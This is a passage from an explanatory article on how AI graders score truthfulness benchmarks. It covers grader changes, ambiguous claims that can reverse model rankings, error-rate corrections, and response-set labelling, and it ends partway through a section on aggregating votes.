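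With 200 old answers in the fixed set, the method detected the new grading model in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 old answers, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. The alarm also tracked other ratings, such as helpfulness, which shifted more than correctness did, so a monitor for correctness alone would probably have done worse. The method never attributed this change to the chatbot, but as Li acknowledges, this is limited evidence of its accuracy because the new model was mostly more lenient and the chatbot alarm responds only to falling scores.

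The stricter prompt was a harder test because it pushed scores down. On chatbot answers, the method wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 answers, and in 10 with a window of 300. On summaries, the larger window reduced the errors from 5 to none. Li counted "grader" as the correct verdict even in the half of these runs where the system had also become worse, since a changed grader makes the other alarm unreliable. A "grader" verdict therefore does not rule out that the system also got worse.

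### How much of the change belongs to the model?

Knowing that the grader changed doesn't show how much the evaluated model improved. Suppose a company reports that its truthfulness score rose from 80% to 84% after it updated both the model and the grader. The new grader scores a fixed set of old answers 3 percentage points higher than the old grader did. Write $S_{\text{old}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$ for scores from the two graders, $A$ for the old model and $B$ for the new one. Then

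$$S_{\text{new}}(B)-S_{\text{old}}(A)=\underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(B)-S_{\text{old}}(B)}_{\text{grader}}+\underbrace{S_{\text{old}}(B)-S_{\text{old}}(A)}_{\text{model}}$$

The total is 4 points. If the grader accounts for 3 of them, about 1 is left for the model.

This subtraction is fair only if the change of grader affects the new model's answers as much as it affected the fixed set. Imagine that the new grader is more lenient only about borderline claims, such as "Remote work usually raises productivity", and accepts 30% of those that the old grader rejected. If such claims make up 10% of the fixed set, the score rises by 3 points. But the new model may make more or fewer of them:

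| Borderline claims in the new model's answers | Due to the grader | Left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 points | +2.5 points |
| 10% | 3 points | +1 point |
| 15% | 4.5 points | −0.5 points |

The same reported scores could therefore result from a real improvement or a slight decline. The questions and the method of splitting answers into claims must also stay the same, because changes in either could account for some of the remaining point.

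The fixed set also has to be large enough. Suppose the new grader changes 13 of 200 answers from false to true and 7 from true to false. The net change is 3 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, so we can tell almost nothing about how much of the rise from 80% to 84% came from the model. With 2,000 answers and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 4.4 points. The model's share of the rise could still be anywhere from −0.4 to 2.4 points, and chance variation in the 80% and 84% themselves would widen that range.

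Zhang and Yang recommend subtracting the shift only when the new grader has moved scores up or down without reordering the answers. If it ranks the answers differently, the evaluator should re-score the old ones, and if it gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use that grader. With true-or-false labels, a grader can't move every answer by the same small amount, so the evaluator has to check whether the labels changed mostly for certain kinds of claims.

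If the company has kept the old model's answers to the full test, it can have the new grader score them too, which avoids the subtraction. It can also have the old grader score the new model's answers, if that grader is still available. If the two graders give different figures for the improvement, the size of the improvement depends on which grader's standard is used.

None of these comparisons shows which grader is more accurate. A newer or larger grader isn't always better. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 graders with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found a robust gain only from 1.7 to 4 billion. Successive releases of MiniMax's models brought no robust gain. Human labels on the fixed set can show whether the extra 3 points come from correcting the old grader's mistakes or from making new ones. Those labels need occasional review too, because experts sometimes change their minds, as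 they did in the DeepFact study.

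## How far can ambiguous answers move a benchmark score or ranking?

Careful graders label a claim differently only when it is ambiguous or borderline, so the share of such claims limits how much the choice of grader can change a score.

### A simple model

Let $t$ be the share of a model's answers that are clearly true, $a$ the share that are ambiguous, and $r$ the share of the ambiguous answers that the grader accepts. All other answers are clearly false. If the grader makes no mistakes on the clear answers,

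$$\text{score}=t+r\,a$$

The score can be anything from $t$ to $t+a$. Suppose 70% of model A's answers are clearly true and 20% are ambiguous, while 78% of model B's are clearly true and only 4% are ambiguous:

| Share of ambiguous answers accepted ($r$) | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.720 | 0.784 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.800 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.880 | 0.816 | A |

The scores cross where

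$$r=\frac{t_B-t_A}{a_A-a_B}=\frac{0.08}{0.16}=0.5$$

A and B can swap places only if this value lies between 0 and 1. If just 10% of A's answers were ambiguous, the formula would give 1.33, and B would lead whichever grader was used.

If a grader is more generous to one model than to another, their order can change even when both have the same share of ambiguous answers. Suppose 10% of each model's answers are ambiguous, and 78% of the first model's answers and 75% of the second's are clearly true. If the grader accepts 30% of the first model's ambiguous answers and 70% of the second's, the first model scores 81% and the second scores 82%.

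Adding test questions narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the grader's effect on the score. For a score of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.5 points with 1,000 questions and about ±0.25 with 100,000. The new questions produce ambiguous answers at the same rate, and the grader treats them the same way, so A's score in the table still ranges from 72% to 88% depending on the grader. A very large test could even make matters worse, because it would show a statistically significant lead for B under a strict grader and for A under a lenient one.

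### Hallucination rates on TruthfulQA

*The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, a 2026 preprint, reports results for five models that each answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The AI grader called 22.4% of the 3,950 responses ambiguous. The overall hallucination rate was 8.9% under the most lenient scoring rule and 31.3% under the strictest.

The gap between the two rates equals the ambiguous share, so the results fit the simple model. If $h$ is the share of ambiguous responses that count as hallucinations,

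$$\text{hallucination rate}=8.9\%+h\times 22.4\%$$

Three people then reviewed 100 of the ambiguous responses and found that 77% were hallucinations the AI grader had missed. With $h=0.77$, the rate is 26.1%, which the preprint treats as the true figure. The small sample alone makes that figure uncertain by about two points either way, and the calculation also assumes that the grader's definite verdicts were right.

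"Ambiguous" here is the AI grader's verdict, and many of these responses were apparently clear enough to people. A second grader, a Claude model, called only 13.7% ambiguous, so a better grader or human review can resolve some of the apparent ambiguity. People also disagree on this test. Two people who labelled 99 TruthfulQA answers for Valjakka and colleagues disagreed on 14, with a kappa of 0.69. Agreement was higher on the trivia questions (0.80) and on those that require combining facts (0.83).

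Some models gave more ambiguous responses than others. The first grader was undecided on 34% of Llama 70B's responses and 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's. Across the six combinations of two graders and three scoring rules, Llama's hallucination rate ranged from 9.8% to 43.8% and GPT-4o's from 7.2% to 27.8%. The ranking of the five models changed five times across these combinations, though a swap between two nearly tied models counts as much as a larger change.

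According to the preprint, the uneven spread biases rankings. If the 77% holds for each model, the lenient rule is more misleading, because it would miss hallucinations in about 26% of Llama's responses and 10% of Claude's.

Graders may have much less to decide when they score the best models. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection-research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test in which 57 models answered questions about 200 invented species names. The leading models gave moderate or extensive made-up information in at most 0.5% of cases, and the weakest in about 65%. Counting "limited" answers as partial hallucinations raised the highest rate to about 92%, but the lowest was still only about 0.5%.

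### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI graders contain ambiguous claims too. These tests score a grader by how often it matches human labels, and evaluators use them to choose one. Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 items from 14 such benchmarks, each with a statement and a source document:

1. Four AI models checked every statement against its document. For 40% of the items, at least one model contradicted the human label.
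2. Three AI graders reviewed the reasoning behind those verdicts. An item stayed in only if all three approved, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and noted whether the AI model's reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable.

An item counted as mislabelled if both readers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, and as an AI model's error if both found the reasoning wrong and nothing debatable. The rest counted as ambiguous. At first the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so the researchers rechecked many of the others for mistakes. They ended up with 159 ambiguous items (9.1% of the 1,749), 117 mislabelled items (6.7%) and 68 errors by the AI models.

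| Type of ambiguity | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name and the document doesn't |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key term is vague or has several meanings |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

The 9.1% covers only items that passed the filter described earlier, which removed about 42% of the original benchmark items as ambiguous or unverifiable. That filter was overcautious, so the share of ambiguous items in the original benchmarks is uncertain, but it could be far above 9.1%. The researchers also never read the items on which all four AI models agreed with the human label, and some of those may be ambiguous too.

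Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous items in a set called GrayFacts. They corrected the mislabelled ones and kept them with the remaining items as ClearFacts. They then scored nine AI graders, all from early 2025 or before, by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. These were the top six before cleaning:

| AI grader | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
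| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) | 7.5 |

Cleaning the benchmark raised every grader's score by 8 to 13 points. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check facts, fell from second to fifth, and the three graders that passed it each moved up one place. The rest of the ranking stayed the same. Before cleaning, the graders in second to fifth place were within four points of each other.

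Ambiguity can't explain all of MiniCheck's fall, because cleaning also corrected 117 labels. The procedure may also have put MiniCheck at a disadvantage. The researchers reviewed a label only if one of four general-purpose AI models had contradicted it, so a wrong label that only MiniCheck had contradicted stayed in the test. They left those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 and other ranked models may reason in ways similar to those four.

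The same selection helps explain why scores on GrayFacts are so low, including a 9.4 that random guessing would easily beat. Each GrayFacts item was included because at least one AI model contradicted its label and gave convincing reasons, and a grader that reasons similarly will usually contradict the label too. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the 14 benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, which may also be true. Agreement between graders is more informative because it doesn't depend on the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

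### How many ambiguous claims do graders accept?

GrayFacts also gives a rough measure of $r$. Seo and colleagues report how often each grader accepted the statements of each type, from which the overall shares follow:

| AI grader | Accepted, no examples in prompt | Accepted, nine examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 39% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 56% | – |

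At o1's acceptance rate of 86%, model A in the hypothetical example leads by 87% to 81%, but at Claude's rate of 39%, model B leads by 80% to 78%. Realistic differences between graders can therefore reverse that ranking. Adding examples to the prompt also changed o1's acceptance rate by 26 points.

The true acceptance rates for ambiguous claims are probably lower, because the selection favoured statements that AI models accept. Most of the labels that the audit changed or removed were "not attributable", meaning that the document doesn't support the statement, and an AI model contradicts that label by accepting the statement.

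### Equally accurate graders

A grader's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is strict or lenient. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared AI graders on 11 datasets with human labels, including a set of dialogue summaries. On those summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of MiniCheck had almost the same balanced accuracy, 68.5% and 68.8%. For one of the systems that wrote the summaries, they gave very different results:

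| | GPT-4 Turbo | Human labels | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 6% | 19% | 31% |
| Summaries with at least one unsupported claim | 19% | 49% | 79% |

GPT-4 Turbo missed many unsupported claims, while MiniCheck rejected many supported ones. The gap is much wider in the second row because one rejected claim fails a whole summary. Scoring whole answers this way makes the result more sensitive to the grader's strictness.

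Rankings were more reliable than these rates. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems that Godbole and Jia compared, and another leading grader misjudged 20%. In every case, the grader either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. No grader reversed a significant difference. Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels contain few errors and little ambiguity, but acknowledge that this may not be true.

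### When the scoring matters more than the training

Small differences between models are the most vulnerable. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five published methods for training models to be more factual. They applied all five to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found hardly any significant improvement over the original. Several scoring choices moved the results more than most of the training methods did:

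| Scoring choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o as the grader | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels change, and the original model's accuracy rises from 41.6% to 46.6% |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | The share of supported claims falls by about 20 points for long answers, and two methods move from below the original model to above it |
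| Give no credit for true but irrelevant claims | The share falls by 4–7 points for biographies and 11–15 for general requests |
| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them 0 | One method's average on general requests rises from 10% to 78% |

The last row covers FAITH, a method that had trained the model to reply in a word or two, so most of its answers contained no claim to check. The result in the third row depends on what counts as a good answer. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model had no information about him and described what garden designers do. Those claims are true, and VeriScore, which automatically extracted claims and checked them against web search results, gave them full credit.

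Large differences again remained when the grader changed. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o scored two of the methods about 18 and 25 points below the original model in accuracy, and they were still far behind with the other grader. The other three methods were within two points of the original, and the best two of those three swapped places between graders.

Two of the researchers also audited 300 claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and 50 from the original. They saw each claim, its surrounding text and the search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell from evidence", and the analysis counted "cannot tell" as unsupported, as VeriScore does. In the model above, this means setting $r$ to 0 for claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

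The two auditors agreed on 78% of the claims they had both labelled, with a kappa of 0.50. They also judged that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims. On the 203 claims where the auditors agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its scores are probably too low.

The size of the effect could be large. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in the original model's biographies. If 97% of those were supported, along with 35% of the claims it rejected, the real share would be

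$$0.35\times 0.97+0.65\times 0.35\approx 0.57$$

This is only an illustration, because the audit mixed biographies with other requests and pooled all six models. It also leaves out the 58 claims the auditors disagreed on, so it can't show an accurate score for those.

### Correcting for known grader errors

If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, it seems natural to correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that statisticians have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, and $\theta$ the model's true accuracy. The grader accepts some correct answers and some incorrect ones, so the raw score is

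$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets a raw score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%, and the formula corrects this to 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. With the same grader, a model that is 90% accurate gets a raw score of 84%. Raw scores from this grader are too high for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it, so they make good and bad models look more alike.

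The evaluator estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ by having people label a sample of answers, called the calibration set. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in that set, the corrected 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even if the AI grader has scored an unlimited number of test answers. Ten times as many human labels would reduce the margin to less than 3 points.

The formula still works if a new test has a different proportion of correct answers, provided that $q_1$ and $q_0$ stay the same. In practice, they often change from one model to the next. When Godbole and Jia estimated a grader's error rates on one system's answers and used them to correct the results for five others, the correction made those results less accurate on three of four datasets. On one set of news summaries, the average gap from the human figure grew from 3.9 to 15.3 points. Part of the problem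 was that a good system makes few errors, so its answers give little evidence of how well a grader catches them.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where correcting an AI grader's scores made a wrong ranking worse. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. After Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval far from zero.

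The formula divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For Mistral Large, this value was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong result, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and relies less on the AI grader when the grader is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5.

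### Why the correction can't settle ambiguous claims

Fiedler's example involves a poor grader, but ambiguous claims create another problem for the correction that a better grader wouldn't solve. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on each label or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, and they treat the result as the truth. But $q_1$, the share of *correct* answers that the grader accepts, has no definite value until someone decides whether "Remote work usually raises productivity" is correct.

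The people who label the calibration set make that decision, because the correction replaces the AI grader's reading with theirs. A perfect correction gives model A a score of 72% if they accept 10% of its ambiguous answers, and 88% if they accept 90%.

Ambiguous answers can also make a grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose the labellers reject all ambiguous answers, while the AI grader accepts 90% of them and makes no mistakes on clear ones:

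| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the labellers | 70% | 78% |
| AI grader's raw score | 88% | 82% |
| "Incorrect" answers that the AI grader rejects | 40% | 84% |
| Score corrected with the model's own error rates | 70% | 78% |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 54% |
| Both corrected with B's error rates | 86% | 78% |

The AI grader applies the same standard to both models. It seems much worse at catching A's errors only because two-thirds of the A answers that the labellers call incorrect are ambiguous, compared with less than a fifth of B's. An evaluator who uses one set of error rates for both models will put A ahead, although the labellers put B ahead by 8 points.

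Correcting the scores with separate error rates for each model restores the labellers' ranking, but that ranking depends on their decision to reject every ambiguous answer. If they had accepted them all, model A would lead by 90% to 82%. A larger calibration set couldn't show which reading of the ambiguous answers is right.

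## How can a grader be checked when a claim has more than one fair reading?

Before relying on an AI grader, evaluators usually compare its labels with people's. As with correcting a score, the difficulty is that someone has to decide which label is right for an ambiguous claim.

### Agreement with the majority

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' long-term memory, is a typical example. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers correct or incorrect, and a majority vote settled disagreements, with a third person joining where necessary. The AI grader matched the final labels on 92.67% of the answers, leaving 22 mismatches. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that a mismatch can mean the AI grader is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the rules allow more than one interpretation.

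The usual check assumes that every item has one right label and that the majority finds it. If some claims have two reasonable labels, the check can favour the worse grader. Suppose a test has 900 clear claims and 100 ambiguous ones. A careful AI grader gets every clear claim right but tends to resolve ambiguity the opposite way from most people. A careless one gets 50 clear claims wrong but resolves ambiguity as most people do:

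| | Clear claims matched | Ambiguous claims matched | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful grader | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Careless grader | 850 | 100 | 95% |

An evaluator who goes by agreement will choose the careless grader, although all of the careful grader's labels are reasonable.

Claude Opus 4.7's advantage over GPT-5.4 under Valjakka and colleagues' faithfulness prompt may have arisen in a similar way.

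### Forced choices and response sets

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" to mean that a grader could consider more than one label reasonable for an item. Their solution starts with how evaluators ask for labels. A forced-choice question makes the grader pick one label, while a response-set question asks for every label that could reasonably apply. With the labels "true" and "false", a grader can give three response sets: only "true", only "false", or both.

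For a single item, this equation connects the two formats:

$$O=F\theta$$

- $\theta$ lists the share of graders who hold each response set.
- $F$ describes how graders choose when they may give only one label. Each entry is the probability that someone with a particular response set picks a particular label.
- $O$ lists the share of graders who end up choosing each label.

Take the claim "Remote work usually raises productivity". Suppose 30% of people accept only "true", 10% accept only "false", and 60% accept both because they see that "productivity" has two meanings. When forced to choose, those who accept both pick "true" 80% of the time. Then

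$$\begin{pmatrix}0.78\\0.22\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.8\\0&1&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.1\\0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives the share who say "true": 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.78. The majority label is therefore "true".

Suppose the evaluator runs two AI graders, P and Q, many times on this claim. P gives the same response sets as people, in the same proportions, but picks "false" 80% of the time when it accepts both labels. It therefore outputs "true" in only 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 42% of its runs. Q never accepts both labels. It accepts only "true" in 78% of its runs and only "false" in the other 22%.

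| | Only "true" | Only "false" | Both | Says "true" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 10% | 60% | 78% |
| P | 30% | 10% | 60% | 42% |
| Q | 78% | 22% | 0% | 78% |

Grader P interprets the claim as people do, even though it seems to disagree with them and grader Q seems to match them perfectly. Replacing the majority label with a soft label doesn't help, because Q's proportions also match people's exactly.

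To compare response sets, Guerdan and colleagues add up the share of graders who accept each label. Among people, 90% accept "true" and 70% accept "false". These add up to more than 100% because many people accept both. P has the same figures, while Q's are 78% and 22%. The distance between a grader and people is the sum of the squared differences, which is 0 for P and

$$(0.90-0.78)^2+(0.70-0.22)^2\approx 0.24$$

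for Q.

However, P is the better choice only if the evaluator also collects response sets in the actual test. If the test forces P to choose one answer, P will still mark this claim false more often than people would, which will lower the tested model's truthfulness score.

### What forced choices can't reveal

An evaluator can learn almost nothing from the 78% figure about how many people accept both labels. It could be nobody, as with Q, or everybody, if they chose "true" 78% of the time. Even if the evaluator knew that people who accept both pick "true" 80% of the time, the share who accept both could be anything from 0 to 97.5%.

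Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only when a task is "fully specified", meaning that every possible response set has its own label. Asking more people to choose between "true" and "false" gives a more precise estimate of the 78% but doesn't show which response sets produced it.

Response sets can also contain mistakes, since a grader may overlook a reading. The full version of the equation therefore has another term:

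$$O=F(E\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ lists the response sets people would give if they worked carefully, and $E$ gives the probability of each slip. Suppose 80% of people would accept both labels on reflection and 20% would accept only "true". If a quarter of the 80% notice just one reading, and they split evenly between the "true" reading and the "false" one, then 30% of all people will answer only "true", 10% only "false" and 60% both, as in the example. So we can't tell from the response sets alone whether people considered every reading.

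### Choosing among nine AI graders

To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks:

1. They took about 200 items per task from existing datasets in which several people had made a forced choice about each item.
2. Each model judged each item ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a response-set prompt.
3. The researchers picked the best grader according to various measures of agreement with people.
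4. They tested how well the chosen grader did at two jobs: deciding which outputs to block, and estimating how many outputs have a certain property, such as being factually consistent.

Guerdan and colleagues found that graders picked using standard forced-choice measures performed as much as 31% worse than graders picked using response sets. In an example on their project page, the standard method ranks the best grader, o3-mini, fourth. In another example, about the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the estimate's error.

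The main weakness of the experiment is that the datasets contained no human response sets, so the researchers simulated them. They used a parameter $\beta$, the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the remote-work example, 22% of people choose "false", and 12% of all people choose it while accepting both labels, so $\beta$ is 0.12 / 0.22, or about 0.55. Nobody measured $\beta$ for the people in these datasets, so the researchers tried a range of values based on how the AI graders behaved.

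The simulation also assumed that people who chose the positive label accepted no other label. In the remote-work example, 78 of every 100 people say "true", and this assumption would be wrong for 48 of them.

The 31% is therefore the largest loss under simulated conditions, not a typical loss. When $\beta$ was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, the best measure based on forced-choice proportions did nearly as well as response sets. The evidence that AI graders differ in how they resolve ambiguity is more direct, because the researchers did collect both kinds of label from them. On the fluency task, the AI graders' values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

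### How far does this apply to truthfulness?

Only two of the 11 tasks are about factuality, and in both, graders judge whether a summary is consistent with its source article. In three more, they judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is similar to checking a claim against a document. The other six cover toxicity, relevance, coherence, fluency, whether a chatbot's reply uses a given fact, and whether a reply is understandable. No task requires graders to find out whether a claim is true of the world.

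The human labels for the two factuality tasks also have problems. QAGS has only three labels per item, which Guerdan and colleagues themselves consider too few to capture the range of interpretations. SummEval has scores from 1 to 5, which Guerdan and colleagues converted by counting 4 and 5 as consistent. Their main analysis assumes that the human raters made no mistakes, but Atasoy and colleagues overturned many of the labels they reviewed in these two datasets.

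The mechanism should still apply to truthfulness, because it follows from the equation whatever the subject. How much it matters depends on the claims. On Calderon and colleagues' questions with clear answers, two AI graders almost always agreed, so there was little risk of choosing the wrong one. The risk is much greater for claims about causes, feelings or "productivity".

### Comparing the grader with another person

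Evaluators who have only forced-choice labels can at least check whether the AI grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models hold their position under challenge, does this. Its AI grader agreed only modestly with people (kappa of 0.41 to 0.47), but two people agreed no better on the same items (0.40). The paper concludes that the main problem is borderline answers rather than a systematic fault in the grader.

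This is plausible but not well established. The comparison uses 30 items, so each kappa could easily be off by 0.3. Similar agreement rates also can't rule out a systematic difference. A grader could resolve nearly every borderline case in the model's favour while people were evenly split, and its rate of agreement with each person might still look normal.

Evaluators often compare the AI grader with a majority or median label but compare people with one another, which favours the AI grader. Suppose everyone, including the AI grader, independently gives the standard label 80% of the time. Two people will agree 68% of the time, but the AI grader will agree with the majority of three people about 74% of the time. The AI grader seems better only because a majority label is less noisy than one person's.

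He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this by comparing each person's label with the combined label of the others. They applied the method to three sets of ratings of software-related items, such as summaries of code. On all three, the AI grader that had done best in the original study scored below the human baseline overall.

AI graders sometimes seemed to beat people on the items that people disputed most, partly because of how researchers select such items. If they pick true-or-false claims on which two people disagree, those two people necessarily agree 0% of the time. Any third grader, even one that flips a coin, must agree with exactly one of them on each claim, so its average agreement with the two is 50%. To check for this effect, He and colleagues put a person in the AI grader's place. On disputed code summaries, that person showed the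 same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo in judging whether the content was adequate. The result concerns software, but the same arithmetic applies to any claim that an AI grader handles ambiguous facts better than people do.

In a larger comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, the three researchers and 13 AI models used the same written rules to classify 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. All but one older, weaker model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On texts that divided the researchers, the models also disagreed more, both with the researchers and with one another. Clarifying a vague rule raised agreement both among people and between people and models.

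This is good evidence that people and AI models find many of the same texts hard, but it doesn't show that they choose the same readings. In the remote-work example, P and people choose different ones. The researchers also wrote the rules with GPT-5.5's help, so the wording may have suited AI models.

*BayesJudge* (2026) uses no agreed labels. Its statistical model of comparisons between two answers estimates how ambiguous each comparison is, what errors each grader tends to make, and whether the order of the answers affects the verdict. But the model assumes that a grader's pattern of errors stays the same, which is doubtful for people who revise their criteria as they work.

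### Recommendations and their costs

Guerdan and colleagues' advice depends on what an evaluator can still change:

| Situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can change the labels or instructions | Fully specify the task, for example with a "maybe" label for items where both answers are reasonable |
| The labels have to stay as they are | Ask people and AI graders for response sets |
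| People have already made forced choices | Collect both kinds of label for a small sample and use it to estimate the missing response sets |
| Only forced choices are available | Compare the proportions who chose each label, not just the majority labels |

With a "maybe" label, the 60% of people who accept both readings of the remote-work claim no longer have to choose one, and Q no longer looks like them. But everyone has to use "maybe" to mean that both answers are reasonable, not that the grader doesn't know. People may also rarely use the label, as happened with the conflicting-evidence label in the VeriTrail study.

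Response sets may take more work to collect when there are many possible labels, because people have to consider each one separately. On a true-or-false question they could save effort, because people don't have to struggle over which label to give. Several people need to label each item, whichever format the evaluator uses. In a simulation, one label per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a grader as three per item on an underspecified task, so clearer labels may be worth the extra work.

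Collecting both kinds of label for a small sample is cheaper. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that about 100 pairs are enough, and in their experiments this worked almost as well as having all the response sets. But the method assumes that forced choices and response sets are linked in the same way for every item in a task, as does the simulation. Real claims probably differ. Someone who marks the remote-work claim "false" may well accept "true" too, which is unlikely for a date of birth. The sample can also contain too few examples of the less common label to give a precise estimate. If 22 of 100 people choose "false" and 12 of those also accept "true", the estimate of $\beta$ is 55%, give or take about 21 percentage points.

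AI graders could help evaluators decide where to focus this effort. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which several AI models disagree. This should find many ambiguous claims, but it will miss any that all the models read the same way.

Another worry is that graders will select both labels whenever a decision is difficult. Guerdan and colleagues reply that a forced choice only hides uncertainty, and that response sets let the evaluator control how to resolve it. That is a fair defence of the format, but it doesn't help evaluators tell a grader who sees two readings from one who is saving effort. To tell them apart, evaluators can include some claims with only one reasonable label and look for graders who select both anyway.

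The researchers also argue that careless response sets do little harm when ranking AI graders, because the mistakes affect only the human side of the comparison. In the simulation behind this argument, the differences between graders were random and unrelated to people's mistakes. If people often overlook a reading and one AI grader overlooks it too, that grader could get an undeserved advantage.

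Finally, the evaluator has to turn the response sets into decisions. Guerdan and colleagues count an item as having a property if the share of graders who accept the label for it is at least a cut-off, $\tau$. With a cut-off of 50%, the remote-work claim counts as false, because 70% of people accept "false". But 90% accept "true", so the claim would count as true if the evaluator applied the same cut-off to that label instead. The evaluator therefore has to choose the label as well as the cut-off.

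The cut-off also affects which AI graders pass the check. Only 22% of Q's runs accept "false". If the cut-off for "false" is 50%, the claim counts as false under people's response sets but not under Q's, so Q fails on this claim. If the cut-off is 75%, the claim doesn't count as false under either, so Q matches people's result even though it missed the second reading. Evaluators should set the cut-off before they see which graders would pass, based on whether accepting a doubtful claim would be worse than rejecting it.

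## Should an evaluation keep disagreement instead of resolving it?

Most datasets contain forced choices rather than response sets, so an evaluator typically has only a few votes on each claim. If three graders label a claim "true" and two label it "false", the evaluator can reduce these votes to one label or keep the split.

### Reducing the votes to one label

If graders disagree about a claim but most call it true, a majority vote records only "true", so the claim looks the same as one that every grader accepted. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Learning from Disagreement*, that majority voting also assumes all graders are equally good at the task.

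Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped that assumption. They worked on patient records, which contain errors, and wanted each observer's error rates even when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Applied to truthfulness labels, their method has three sets of unknowns:

- $z_i$ is the true label of claim $i$.
- $\pi_k$ is the share of all claims whose true label is $k$.
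- $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that grader $j$ writes label $l$ when the true label is $k$.

The method can start from the votes, so a claim with three "true" votes out of five begins with a 60% probability of being true. It then alternates between two steps:

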